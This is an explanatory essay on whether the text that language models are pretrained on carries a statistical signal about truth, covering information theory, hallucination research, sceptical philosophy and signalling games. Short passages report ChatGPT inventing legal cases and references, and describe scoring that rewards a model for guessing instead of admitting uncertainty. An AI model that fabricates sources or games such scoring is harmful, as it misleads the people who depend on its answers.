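# Is the text that language models learn from random with respect to truth?

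## What would it mean for text to be random with respect to truth?

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers train it only to predict how text continues, using a very large body of writing called the pretraining corpus. The result is a base model. To make chatbots such as ChatGPT, developers train a base model further on instructions, people's ratings or answers that someone has checked.

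Nobody has marked which sentences in the pretraining corpus are true. Some people infer that the text carries no signal about truth, so a model can learn from it only what people tend to write, not what is true. Others reply that many of people's reasons for writing make what they write depend on the facts. The disagreement depends on what "no signal" means, and that phrase has an exact definition.

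### Training on text that nobody has labelled

A model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Suppose a page in the corpus contains the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra". After "is", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 40% to "Canberra", 35% to "Sydney" and the rest to thousands of others. The training program compares these probabilities with the word the writer used, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make "Canberra" slightly more probable next time. If a page's author wrote "Sydney" instead, the program raises the probability of "Sydney" in the same way.

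For each token, the model incurs a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that token. The average penalty over the whole corpus is lowest when the model gives every continuation a probability equal to its share in the text, which is frequency matching. If seven pages in ten name Canberra as Australia's capital and three name Sydney, and nothing else on those pages helps to predict which name comes next, the best forecast is 70% Canberra and 30% Sydney. Whether a statement is true does not affect the penalty. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) similarly notes that pretraining differs from traditional machine learning in that the statements come without "true/false" labels.

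There is too much text to label by hand. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts the typical corpus at 200 billion to 20 trillion tokens. Much of that comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of over 300 billion web pages, whose most frequent sites include Blogspot, Wikipedia, eBay and the European Union's pages. Developers add books and computer code, and according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), they usually keep the detailed composition private.

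*Olmo 3* (2025) is an exception, because it documents the corpus behind a fully open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The developers began with 252.6 billion web documents. They removed spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages without English text, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. A small classifier then scored each page for quality by its resemblance to collections of chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations. No step checks whether the text is accurate, though the quality filter may favour accurate pages indirectly if careful writers also tend to write clear explanations.

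### The definition

Take a family of questions that share a list of possible answers, for instance whether each of a thousand minerals scratches glass. Every question has a true answer, and the corpus contains sentences that assert an answer. Text is random with respect to truth on these questions if the probability that a writer asserts an answer is the same whether or not that answer is true. With A for the true answer and S for the asserted one, the condition is

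P(S = s | A = a) = P(S = s), for every s and every a.

If text were random with respect to truth, people would write "it scratches glass" as often about talc as about diamond. The definition has to cover a family of questions, such as whether each mineral scratches glass, because probabilities can only be compared across true answers that vary, and a single question has only one.

Equivalently, the mutual information between assertion and fact is zero. Mutual information is the average amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Shannon introduced it in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), and it is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted web pages used as training text by topic and format and found a normalised mutual information of about 0.10 between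 the two, on a scale where 0 means independence. Knowing that a page is a tutorial therefore gives only a weak hint about its subject. If text were random with respect to truth, the figure for assertion and fact would be exactly 0.

Even a slight statistical dependence between the text and the truth makes the text informative. Calling the text random is therefore an extreme claim, much stronger than three others that people confuse with it.

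A corpus can contain many errors without being random with respect to truth. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) takes it as inevitable that a large corpus contains "errors and half-truths". Errors weaken the dependence of text on fact but don't necessarily remove it. Similarly, a thermometer that is a degree or two off all year still gives higher readings in summer.

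Text can be random with respect to truth without half of it being false. On a yes/no question whose two answers are equally common, a writer who ignores the facts will be right about half the time, but on other questions the share can be higher or lower. Suppose it rains one day in ten in a town, and a local web page prints "no rain today" every morning. The page is right nine days in ten, even though what it prints does not depend on the weather. The share of true sentences in a text therefore means little until it is compared with the share that a writer who ignored the facts would have got right.

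Text can depend on what is true even though no labels mark which statements are true. For example, the readings in a notebook of temperatures depend on the temperature, even if the notebook has no column for which readings are correct.

The mistakes of a trained model do not prove that its training text is random with respect to truth either. Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum error rate for base models on the assumption that every sentence in the training text is correct. Their standard example is birthdays. No pattern predicts a person's birthday, so a model can only learn it from a text that states it. If 20% of the birthdays in the corpus appear there exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to produce false dates for at least 20% of them. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, call such facts "arbitrary", in contrast to systematic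 ones such as the results of arithmetic. A birthday is arbitrary in the sense that nothing else predicts it, but the entry in a register of births depends almost perfectly on the true date.

### How much one assertion can tell

For a yes/no question with both answers equally likely beforehand, one number is enough to describe a simple source: its reliability q, the probability that its assertion gives the right answer. If the source goes wrong as often when the truth is "yes" as when it is "no", the information in one assertion is

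I = 1 − H(q), where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

The 1 is the one bit of uncertainty a reader starts with. H(q), the binary entropy, is the uncertainty that remains afterwards about whether the source is right in this case.

| Reliability q | Bits in one assertion | Probability of "yes" after the source asserts "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.03 | 60% |
| 0.75 | 0.19 | 75% |
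| 0.9 | 0.53 | 90% |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 10% |

As a source's accuracy rises above one half, the information in each of its assertions grows slowly at first. One assertion from a source that is right nine times in ten carries about eighteen times as much information as one from a source that is right six times in ten, and a reader with only the weaker source would be unwise to bet much on it. But the weaker source still provides about 0.03 bits per assertion, and the information from many weak sources can add up.

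The source in the last row is right only one time in ten, but it carries exactly as much information as one that is right nine times in ten, because a reader who knows its record can reverse every answer. A corpus of consistent lies would therefore be almost entirely false but not random with respect to truth. A reader who doesn't know the record and believes the source will be wrong nine times in ten, more often than if they had guessed by flipping a coin.

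Reversing a source's answers also works well only when there are two possible answers. Suppose a source is always wrong about birthdays and is equally likely to give any of the wrong dates. Each date it gives rules out one day and leaves 364, which provides about 0.004 bits of information.

### Why chance is rarely one half

If a question has m equally likely answers, text written without regard to the facts is right one time in m, which is the chance level. It equals 50% only when m is 2, and most assertions answer questions with far more possible answers. In OpenAI's example, a guessed birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues count 364 false birthday claims and one correct one for each person, and treat the true/false question as the special case with only one wrong answer.

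If people wrote birthdays without regard to truth, about 99.7% of those sentences would be false. If they assigned capitals to countries by drawing from a list of two hundred capital cities, 99.5% would be false, and if they drew from all towns, nearly all would be false. If half the birthdays in a collection of web pages are wrong, the text is still right about 180 times as often as it would be by chance.

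Suppose that writers complete the sentence "X invented plastic" with 81 different names. The right name appears in 20% of the sentences, and each of the 80 wrong names appears in 1%. Four in five sentences are false, but the right name is still 20 times as frequent as any wrong name, and about 16 times as frequent as it would be if writers chose among the 81 names at random.

If the same proportions held across a whole family of such questions, with all 81 names equally likely at the start, one could also work out the information in a single sentence:

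- Before reading, the doubt is log₂ 81, or 6.34 bits.
- After reading, it is still uncertain whether the sentence is right, which accounts for 0.72 bits.
- In the 80% of cases where the sentence is wrong, any of the other 80 names could be the right one, which adds 0.8 × log₂ 80, or 5.06 bits.

The difference is 0.56 bits, so one sentence from this mostly false collection carries slightly more information than a yes/no answer from a source that is right nine times in ten.

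How often a model trained on such text names the right inventor depends on how one draws answers from it. A model that matches the frequencies in the text, picking names at random in proportion to their probabilities, would be wrong four times in five. The same model would be right every time if it were set to give its single most probable answer. This is because it gives the true name a higher probability than any single false name, but a lower probability than all the false names combined.

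The ambiguity affects measurement. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov objects to the usual test, which compares the correct answer with one wrong answer. If the error can take N forms, a model that only reproduces frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong answer 0.5/N. It therefore assigns the correct answer a higher probability whenever N is 2 or more, without any preference for correct answers. Krestnikov proposes adding up the probability of every wrong answer that the error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduces frequencies then scores exactly 50%, however many forms the error takes.

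### What the count leaves out

The definition applies to assertions, which are sentences put forward as true, and much of a corpus consists of other things. Questions, lines in a novel, steps in a recipe and most computer code are neither true nor false, although a recipe can fail and a program can crash.

Estimates of how much text there is of each kind depend on the collection and the classifier. In 200 billion tokens of cleaned Common Crawl text, Wettig and colleagues put personal blogs at 22.9%, product pages at 11.5%, news articles at 9.0%, comment sections at 8.3%, tutorials at 3.6% and creative writing at 1.9%. For another web collection, *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) reports roughly 416 billion tokens of opinion, 421 billion of advertising and commercial pages, 314 billion of forum discussion, 100 billion of instructions and 20 billion of lyrics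 and poems, with some documents counted under more than one heading. It also reports 306 billion tokens of machine translation, in which a person made the claim in another language and software produced the English wording.

Openly fictional text is evidently a small part of the web. Ordinary pages are harder to classify because they can mix assertions with other text. An advertisement for a kettle may state its capacity, which is right or wrong, and also promise that it will transform the kitchen, which is hardly an assertion. These figures come from labels for whole pages, so they don't show what share of the text is assertions.

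The percentage of text that is true depends on the unit counted. Academic documents make up about 2% of the documents in the final Olmo 3 mix but 13.6% of its tokens, because papers are long. If papers are more accurate than the average page, the corpus is more accurate by token than by document. Counting distinct claims gives another answer, because a rumour repeated on a thousand pages counts only once. The difference can be large, since exact copies made up 67% of the web documents that remained after the Olmo developers' first filters.

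Developers then change the proportions again. An example scheme in the Olmo 3 paper drops the lowest-scoring 40% of pages and repeats the highest-scoring 5% seven times. The relevant unit for training a model is the token, counted with repetitions, because the penalty applies to each token every time it appears in training. Claims would be a more natural unit for judging how well people know the world.

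### Independent and coherent errors

How the errors are distributed matters as well as how many there are. In the example of the 81 names, the wrong answers are scattered, as one would expect if each writer misremembered or misread in their own way. Such errors are independent. Suppose instead that a popular film credited the wrong chemist, and that everyone who gets the answer wrong got it from the film. The right name still has 20% of the sentences, but a single wrong name now has the other 80%. Errors that agree because they follow one rule or one story are coherent.

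Krestnikov built training text of both kinds. In both versions of the mathematical corpora, half of the solutions are wrong. In one version, each wrong solution contains an error chosen at random from those the generator could make on that problem, 12 on average. In the other, all wrong solutions to a given type of problem follow the same false rule, so each problem has only one possible wrong answer.

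Krestnikov drew the same contrast in a second pair of corpora, made from Wikipedia paragraphs. In the corpus with independent errors, a random name of the same type replaces each name, so names that belong together no longer appear together. In the corpus with coherent errors, the same swaps apply throughout, so every "France" becomes "Japan", every "Paris" becomes "Tokyo", and the altered paragraphs agree with one another.

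By the definition above, the text with the fixed swaps is not random with respect to truth, because its sentences still depend on the facts. If each name has its own replacement, anyone with the list of swaps could undo them and recover the original. Random replacement destroys the information that the names carried, so no list could bring it back. But a reader without a list might become suspicious of the random version because it contains contradictions. The version with fixed swaps is consistent, and it carries more information about the world in a form that this reader cannot use.

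## What do the sceptics claim about training text and truth?

The best-known sceptics about language models claim that developers don't train the models to tell the truth, that nothing inside the models represents truth, or that people shouldn't rely on what the models produce. They do not claim that the training text is random with respect to truth. None of their claims implies that the text carries no signal about truth, though it is easy to draw that conclusion.

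### Indifference to truth

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, object to "hallucination", the usual word for a chatbot's confident false answer. The word suggests that a chatbot normally perceives the world and sometimes misperceives it. They argue that a chatbot perceives nothing and produces true and false sentences by the same process. They prefer "bullshit", in the sense the philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the word in a 1986 essay.

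Frankfurt contrasts bullshit with lying. A liar says something he believes is false and wants the listener to believe it, so he has to consider the facts as he sees them. A bullshitter ignores the facts, though he may still say something true. Hicks and his co-authors give as examples a student who wants to sound as if he had done the reading, a politician who says what will please voters, and a dilettante spinning an interesting story.

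Frankfurt's essay describes bullshit in two slightly inconsistent ways. In most places, a lack of concern for truth is enough, but in one passage he adds that the bullshitter always deceives people about what he is up to. Hicks and colleagues use this difference to distinguish two kinds of bullshit. Soft bullshit is anything a speaker says without concern for its truth and without meaning to mislead the audience about his aims. A cigarette advertisement that presents smokers as being as brave as cowboys is soft bullshit, because the advertiser hardly pretends to believe it. Hard bullshit, such as the student's essay, shows the same lack of concern for truth but is also meant to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims.

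Hicks and colleagues argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit because it is indifferent to truth whether or not it has intentions. If it has no intentions, it does not intend to convey truths. If it does have intentions, they must reflect its design, and its developers designed it to produce text that readers can't tell from human writing. Its aim would then be to be convincing, whether or not what it produces is accurate.

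"ChatGPT is bullshit" applies the term to ChatGPT but not to a rock, which also lacks intentions, because ChatGPT produces sentences that look like assertions and people built it to do so. The paper is more cautious about hard bullshit. It argues that if a system's function can count as an intention, then ChatGPT's is to pass for an ordinary partner in conversation, which misleads people about what it is. But the paper accepts that this argument depends on controversial views about mind and meaning.

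The sceptics' argument would work equally well if every sentence in the training text were true, because it is about what the system is for. Hicks and colleagues allow that the text may be informative, in a passage that Willison (2024) reproduced on his blog. They write that a sentence may be a likely continuation because it is true. If people do somewhat better than guessing, they argue, a true sentence will have a higher probability than a false one. A chatbot could then be more accurate than chance without any intention to convey truths, just as a good bluffer includes some truth to convince.

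The concession needs a small correction, because the true answer can be more likely than any single false answer but less likely than all the false answers combined, as in the example of the 81 names.

### What a listener can learn from someone who doesn't care

People can learn from a liar if they know how he lies. *Learning from AI's Bullshit* gives the example of a friend who wants everyone to think he is an insomniac and always understates how much he slept. If he claims three hours, a listener who knows his habit can infer that he slept longer. But if the friend has no idea how long he slept, and says "three hours" only because it sounds low, the listener learns nothing about how long he slept.

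The example is correct, but the friend in it both stops caring about the truth and stops basing his answer on how long he slept. Only the second change makes his answer uninformative about his sleep. If he didn't care whether he was right but read the number off a sleep tracker because that was easier than making one up, his answers would be as accurate as the tracker. Indifference to truth is an attitude, whereas randomness with respect to truth is a statistical relation, so a writer can be indifferent while his text still depends on the facts.

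The same goes for a corpus that contains a lot of careless writing. *The BS-Meter* (2024) partly explains the sloppy language of chatbots by their software and the business models behind them, but it also investigates whether human writing already contained the same kind of language. Suppose it did, and on a large scale. Say that on some yes/no question with equally likely answers, 60% of assertions come from people who ignore the facts and are right half the time, and 40% come from people who are right nine times in ten. A reader who can't tell the two groups apart faces a source with a reliability of

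0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66.

One assertion from this mixture carries about 0.08 bits, roughly a seventh of what an assertion from the careful group carries. Careless writers of this kind greatly weaken the signal, but they could remove it completely only if nobody else wrote about the question.

### Parrots and encyclopaedias

Other sceptics deny that language models have anything to do with truth. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) quotes two influential statements of this view. In one, from 2021, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors describe a language model as a "stochastic parrot" that stitches together "sequences of linguistic forms" (words and their order) according to how they tend to combine, "without any reference to meaning". They argue that a model trained on forms has no intention to communicate, no model of the world and no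 idea of what its reader is thinking.

The other statement comes from Murray Shanahan, who wrote in 2022 that a base model only predicts sequences of words. Some of those sequences express propositions, which are true or false, but he holds that they are special only to the people asking the questions. On his view, the processes inside the model "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth" of the words it predicts. Shanahan does allow that a model can contain knowledge as an encyclopaedia does, though someone who says that Wikipedia "knew" that Burundi was south of Rwanda is using a figure of speech.

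His comparison assumes that text can carry a great deal of information about the world. An encyclopaedia's contents depend closely on the facts because its writers looked them up, even though the encyclopaedia itself has no beliefs. The parrot comparison is equally compatible with text being informative. A parrot that repeated a weather forecaster's forecast each morning would give its listeners useful information about the weather without understanding any of it.

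### Four separate claims

Arguments about language models and truth often run together four claims:

- The corpus carries no signal about truth.
- Truth plays no part in the training objective.
- The trained model does not represent what is true.
- The model's output is unreliable.

The claim about the training objective is correct for pretraining, but it describes the training program and implies nothing about the text. A developer could apply the same penalty to a register of births and to a file of random dates, and only the register would depend on when people were born.

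If the corpus really did carry no signal, much would follow. A theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, rules out getting more information about the facts from a text by processing it than the text contained. If A stands for the true answers to a family of questions, T for the whole corpus and M for a model whose only connection with those answers is the corpus, then

I(A; M) ≤ I(A; T).

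If the right-hand side is zero, so is the left. The base model's answers would then be independent of the truth, and it could be no more accurate than the best guesser who knew nothing about the individual questions. T has to be the whole corpus because a model might work out an answer from sentences about something else. For example, random answers to one set of sums would do little harm if the rest of the corpus taught arithmetic correctly.

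Unreliable output doesn't show that the training text is random with respect to truth. Hicks and colleagues mention a lawyer who used ChatGPT to prepare a brief in 2023 and found that most of the cases it cited did not exist. They also describe researchers who asked ChatGPT for evidence on a biological topic and received five invented references. Both episodes show that ChatGPT was unreliable at citing sources, but not that judges and biologists cite works at random. A model can make many errors about facts that are always correct in its training text, as with the birthdays that Kalai and colleagues discuss.

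Unreliable output does not prove that a model fails to represent the truth, either. Suppose a web page begins "Ten things everyone believes about the brain" and then lists popular myths. A good predictor should give the myths a high probability, whatever else it may have learned about brains. It is predicting how the page continues, so its prediction should not be read as its best estimate of the facts.

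Conversely, a system can be reliable without representing truth. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, discuss Blockhead, a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981. It converses by looking up each remark in a huge database of possible exchanges and giving the stored reply. If the people who filled the database were careful, Blockhead would answer accurately, although nothing in the machine distinguishes a true sentence from a false one. Millière and Buckner point out that language models are not literally Blockheads, since they produce text that is not in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount.

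### Tracking the truth for some other purpose

Some sceptics draw conclusions about what is inside a language model from its training objective, and this is the most important inference in dispute. Hicks and colleagues reason this way when they write that language models "are not designed to represent the world at all", as does Shanahan when he argues that a system that models which words follow which can't be sensitive to truth.

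Levinstein and Herrmann reply that tracking the truth may be a good way to predict words. They compare a model to an investor who cares only about profit. She still needs accurate beliefs about how companies will perform in order to make money. They also point to evolution, which does not select for truth as such. True beliefs often help creatures survive and reproduce, so creatures can come to have them anyway.

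The saving in a language model's penalty can be large. Suppose a corpus contains multiplication exercises with three-digit answers, and that the writers get 95% of them right, with their errors scattered evenly over the other three-digit numbers. A model that has learned only to expect three digits spreads its probability evenly over all 900 numbers and incurs an average penalty of log₂ 900, or 9.8 bits per answer. A model that works out the product, gives it a probability of 95% and spreads the rest evenly incurs about 0.8 bits. Learning to multiply therefore reduces the penalty by nine bits per exercise, even though the formula for the penalty doesn't mention multiplication.

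If the writers had chosen three-digit numbers at random as their answers, working out the product would not help a model predict the text. Levinstein and Herrmann's argument therefore depends on the text being informative about the facts, because otherwise training would not push a model to track them.

Even with informative text, a model gains by predicting what writers will put, which is true only when they are right. If nearly everyone made the same mistake in a certain kind of sum, a model could lower its penalty by reproducing it. Levinstein and Herrmann list several properties that would be hard to tell apart from truth on a typical set of test sentences, such as being both true and commonly believed, or being either true or found in textbooks. A model may predict text better by tracking one of these properties where it differs from truth.

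Levinstein and Herrmann also accept that true beliefs are not always useful. In some models of evolution, an organism does better if it misperceives its payoffs, and in others, learning about the environment at all is not worth the effort. They conclude that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question. Their own tests of two methods for reading beliefs from a model's internal numbers were discouraging, but the failure of those methods does not settle whether the models have beliefs.

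Levinstein and Herrmann take three conditions for representing truth from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. A pattern inside the model must carry information about whether a statement is true, the model must use the pattern for its task, and it must be possible for the pattern to be wrong. To show why use matters, they imagine someone who forecasts share prices by listening to an uncle who is always wrong. If the uncle predicts a rise, the forecaster predicts a fall. The forecasts are accurate, but they are not the uncle's beliefs, because he buys shares according to his own predictions. Similarly, a researcher might extract accurate answers from a model that does not use them itself.

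A sceptic can still object that a pattern that meets all three conditions may not be a belief about the world. Levinstein and Herrmann leave this open. They suggest finding out which hidden quantities a model uses to predict text, then asking whether any of them can be true or false.

Millière and Buckner call the faulty inference the "redescription fallacy". People commit it when they argue that language models only predict the next token, because developers pretrained them to do that, and therefore can't have abilities such as reasoning. This confuses the objective that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does. They don't infer from this that models do reason. They note that models sometimes fail when someone rewords a familiar task, and that success on a test may come from shallow patterns that happen to go with the right answers. To settle such questions, they recommend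 controlled experiments and studies of the mechanisms inside trained models.

### What developers train for after pretraining

A second mistake in the redescription fallacy is forgetting that pretraining is only the first stage of training. According to Millière and Buckner, developers usually then train the base model on selected examples of prompts and good responses, which teach it to hold a conversation. Next, they ask people to rank the model's responses and adjust it to favour the kind that people rank highly, aiming to make it helpful, honest and harmless. A chatbot's full training objective therefore includes more than predicting text.

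How much truth matters in this stage depends on what the developers reward. People who rank two answers may prefer the true one, but only if they can tell which it is. They may also prefer an answer that is fluent or flattering. Their ranking is a kind of assertion, which can be more or less reliable. When developers reward a model for answers they can check, such as the solution to an equation, the reward depends directly on whether the answer is right, so truth is part of the objective for at least those questions.

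Rewards can also encourage falsehood. In *Output first*, Wyatt quotes OpenAI's researchers, who blame hallucinations on training and evaluation that "reward guessing over acknowledging uncertainty". Suppose a test gives one point for a correct birthday and nothing for either a wrong one or "I don't know". A random guess then scores 1/365 of a point on average, slightly more than the honest "I don't know". The test therefore encourages a model to produce false dates, even though the score depends on the truth.

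Wyatt summarises a criticism of Hicks and colleagues by Gunkel and Coghlan (2025), who appeal to this later training. They observe that models tuned for correctness appear to track truth, and conclude that calling such models wholly indifferent to it is misleading. Hicks and colleagues could answer that a system can track truth without caring about it, as their own remark about beating chance implies. That answer would justify the word "indifferent", but users would then learn little from the word about how often the system is right.

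Training after pretraining can't change what the corpus contained, so if the corpus were random with respect to truth, developers would have to supply every fact through their examples and rewards.

### Judging the text by its content

Gunkel and Coghlan also object that comparing a chatbot to a human bullshitter treats it too much like a person, because a human bullshitter could care about the truth and it is highly contentious whether a chatbot could. Their other objection is that, on the account Hicks and colleagues give, everything a language model produces is bullshit, including its correct and useful answers. They would rather judge the output by faults such as falsity, exaggeration or shallowness.

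Wyatt illustrates the difference with two examples. Someone asks ChatGPT for five recent articles on a theory of truth, and it lists five that do not exist. Someone else asks Anthropic's chatbot Claude to criticise a draft paper, and it finds serious flaws the author missed. It seems natural to call the list bullshit but not the criticism, although similar processes produced both. Wyatt proposes that an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it fails to advance any of the inquiry's aims. He grants that Gunkel and Coghlan's objections are not decisive, since someone might construct a better account based on the speaker's attitude.

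Bullshit in this sense can be informative. Wyatt takes an example from the philosopher Florian Cova, in which a tourist in Nice orders "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence" and receives sardines in oil. The description is inflated, but whoever wrote the menu did not choose it at random, and an experienced customer could guess roughly what the dish contained, though the tourist could not. A sentence can therefore depend on the facts and still be useless or misleading to a particular reader, which matters when people judge web pages by how they sound.

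### Whether accurate output is testimony

A sceptic can accept that a model's answer is accurate and still deny that it is testimony. People give testimony when they tell someone that something is so and stand behind it. If a neighbour recommends a boiler, the listener can ask how long she has owned it, and can blame her if she made the story up. A model might generate the same recommendation word for word without anyone having owned the boiler, and nobody would have vouched for it even if every statement in it happened to be true.

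The difference shrinks when a person checks the text. If the neighbour asked a model to draft her recommendation, checked each sentence against her own experience and corrected any errors, she would be vouching for the result. If she posted the draft without reading it, she would be presenting unchecked text as her own experience.

Something can be informative without being anyone's testimony. People rely on a thermometer reading because thermometers have usually been right, even though nobody vouches for that particular reading. They could rely on a model for the same kind of reason if they knew how often its answers to similar questions had proved correct.

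Some pages in the training corpus come from machines, and many of its sentences assert nothing. But much of the rest, unlike the model's output, comes from people who were telling readers that something was true, and whom readers could blame if it was false.

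## Could people share a language if they wrote without regard to truth?

Several philosophers have argued that words can have shared meanings only if what people assert depends, at least some of the time, on the facts. If they are right, no community could use its language without regard to truth, and we can know this without examining any text. The arguments differ in how much accuracy they require, but none requires much.

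### A signalling game with two lanterns

In his book *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis introduced a simple model of how signals get their meaning. His example comes from the American Revolution. A sexton in Boston can see whether the British troops are setting out by land or by sea. Paul Revere, who has to warn the countryside, can't see the troops, but he can see whether the sexton has hung one lantern or two in the church tower.

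Skyrms (2008) describes the general form of the game in *Signals*. Chance determines the state of the world, and a sender observes it and sends a signal. A receiver who sees only the signal then chooses an act. Exactly one act is right for each state, and sender and receiver get the same payoff, so they have no reason to deceive each other. The simplest version has two states, two signals and two acts. *David Lewis in the Lab* (2015), an experimental study of the game, calls it unbiased when the two states are equally likely.

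One lantern has no meaning at the start. The sexton can use a different signal for each route, in either of two ways, or he can hang the same number whatever the troops do. Revere can likewise act on the signal in either of two ways or ignore it. These are some of the combinations:

| Sexton's plan | Revere's plan | Right warnings | Bits about the route in each signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for land, two for sea | Takes one as land, two as sea | 100% | 1 |
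| Two for land, one for sea | Takes two as land, one as sea | 100% | 1 |
| One for land, two for sea | Takes two as land, one as sea | 0% | 1 |
| Always one | Always warns of an attack by land | 50% | 0 |

The last column measures how far a signal s changes the probabilities of the states t:

I(s) = Σ P(t | s) log₂ [P(t | s) / P(t)], summed over the states.

A lecture from NYU calculates how much information a signal carries when each of two states has its own signal. Seeing the signal raises the probability of one state from 0.5 to 1 and lowers the other's to 0, so the signal carries 1 × log₂(1/0.5), or one bit. If the sexton always hangs one lantern, both probabilities stay at 0.5, and the signal carries no information because log₂(0.5/0.5) is zero.

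Lewis was interested in equilibria, which are pairs of plans in which neither player could do better by changing only his own. He called the first two combinations in the table signalling systems. The last is also an equilibrium. While the sexton ignores the troops, every plan open to Revere gives the right warning half the time, so he has no reason to look at the tower. If looking required even a short walk, he would do better to stay at home. And while Revere isn't looking, the sexton gains nothing by watching the troops.

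The sexton's signals in this equilibrium are random with respect to truth, because their probability is the same whichever route the troops take. The game therefore allows signals to be uninformative, but then nobody would have a reason to attend to them, and one lantern would have no meaning.

In the third combination, the signals carry a full bit and Revere is always wrong. This isn't an equilibrium, because either player could get every warning right by reversing his own plan, so consistent lying can't last in this game. If the sexton always reversed the agreed code, Revere would learn to read the lanterns the other way round, and the sexton would then be telling the truth in a different code. According to Skyrms, this symmetry between the two codes makes the meaning of the signals purely conventional.

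### Finding a code without an agreement

The sexton and the rider could agree on a code because they already shared a language. Skyrms asks whether players could find one without any agreement. In one of his models, the sender has an urn for each state, containing balls that stand for the two signals, and the receiver has an urn for each signal, containing balls that stand for the two acts. The sender draws a ball from the urn for the current state and sends the signal it stands for. The receiver then draws a ball from the urn for that signal and performs the act it stands for. After a success, each player adds another ball of the kind they drew to the same urn.

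The players in this model don't plan, and their signals are random at first. Skyrms reports a proof that, in the unbiased game, they still end up in a signalling system with probability one. A chance success makes the same choice slightly more likely next time, and this small advantage grows.

A shared language is less likely to evolve when one state is much more common than the other. If the troops go by land nine times in ten, Revere can ignore the tower, always warn of an attack by land and be right 90% of the time. A perfect code would add only ten percentage points. Skyrms finds that evolution can then leave a population with senders who ignore the state, some always sending one signal and some always the other. He describes such outcomes as fragile, because a small change in the assumptions about how plans spread can greatly change the set of equilibria. In the model, uninformative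 talk can still persist where one answer is nearly always right, as with the web page that prints "no rain today" every morning.

All these results assume common interest. A seller and a buyer may want different things, and the sender then has a reason to mislead.

### Lewis's convention of truthfulness and trust

A language has far more sentences than the sexton has signals. Lewis extended his account to languages in "Languages and Language" (in *Language, mind, and knowledge*, ed. Gunderson, 1975). He treats a language as a function that pairs sentences with meanings. There are endlessly many such functions, and Lewis argues that one of them, L, is the language of a particular population because that population has a convention of truthfulness and trust in L.

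As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the two terms, speakers are truthful in L if they say only things they believe, taking each sentence in the meaning that L gives it. Hearers are trusting in L if they believe what others tell them, understood in the same way. Lewis's definition of a convention has six conditions:

- Nearly everyone conforms to the regularity.
- They believe that the others conform.
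- This belief gives each of them a reason to conform too.
- They prefer that everyone conform rather than almost everyone.
- A different regularity could have served the same purpose.
- All of this is common knowledge among them.

Lewis argued that truthfulness in English is a convention because the alternative is truthfulness in another language, such as Welsh, rather than universal lying. People everywhere have reasons to tell each other the truth, and convention determines which language they use to do it.

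Lewis required only truthfulness in *Convention* and later added trust. Schwarz, in *Language Use Without Trust*, wonders whether he had good reasons for the addition. Trust helps to explain why a speaker bothers to be truthful, because she benefits when her hearers believe her and gets no direct benefit, as a speaker, from other speakers' truthfulness. The requirement may still look unnecessary, since hearers who expect only true sentences will normally believe them, but without it that part of the speaker's motive is left out.

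Truthfulness in Lewis's sense ties what people say to what they believe, and leaves open whether their beliefs are right. Suppose that on yes/no questions people say what they believe 90% of the time, and that their beliefs are right 80% of the time. If lies are equally common whether the belief is right or wrong, the reliability of an assertion is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

If their beliefs were right only half the time, the result would be 0.5 however sincere they were. Honest people who knew nothing about a subject would keep Lewis's convention perfectly, yet what they wrote on that subject would be random with respect to truth.

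The convention also survives many violations. People lie, joke and exaggerate, and others still understand them. Lewis considered a population that speaks ironically more often than not, and held that such people are truthful in their language though not literally truthful. He did not say how many lies would end a convention.

Lewis later discussed another limit in *Meaning Without Use*. People never utter most sentences of their language, so they never utter them falsely, and truthfulness in those sentences is trivial. Two languages could agree on every sentence that people use and differ on all the rest, and the convention would fit both equally well. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2011) raise the related difficulty that the definition doesn't explain how particular sentences get their particular meanings.

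Readers nevertheless often understand new sentences, because they know the words and the rules for combining them. Someone who has learned "moon", "made of" and "cheese" from ordinary talk understands "The moon is made of cheese", although nobody has ever used that sentence to report a fact. A whole subject can therefore be full of false sentences that make sense, provided their words are used more reliably elsewhere.

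### Reid and Hume on believing other people

Long before Lewis, philosophers disagreed about why people trust what others tell them. The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), explained this trust by two complementary inborn principles. The principle of veracity is a tendency to speak the truth and to use words to convey what one really thinks. Reid thought it operates even in the greatest liars, who speak the truth a hundred times for every lie. The principle of credulity applies to hearers, and *T. Reid's argument* quotes his definition of it: "a disposition to confide in the veracity of others".

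Reid's evidence that credulity is inborn is that small children believe nearly everything they are told and become more cautious as they encounter deceit. If people learned to trust testimony from experience, trust should be weakest in small children and grow with experience. Diller, in *Refining Reid's principle of credulity*, restates the idea as a rule to accept what others assert, with exceptions that people learn as they grow up. Because people learn different exceptions, two people can respond differently to the same report.

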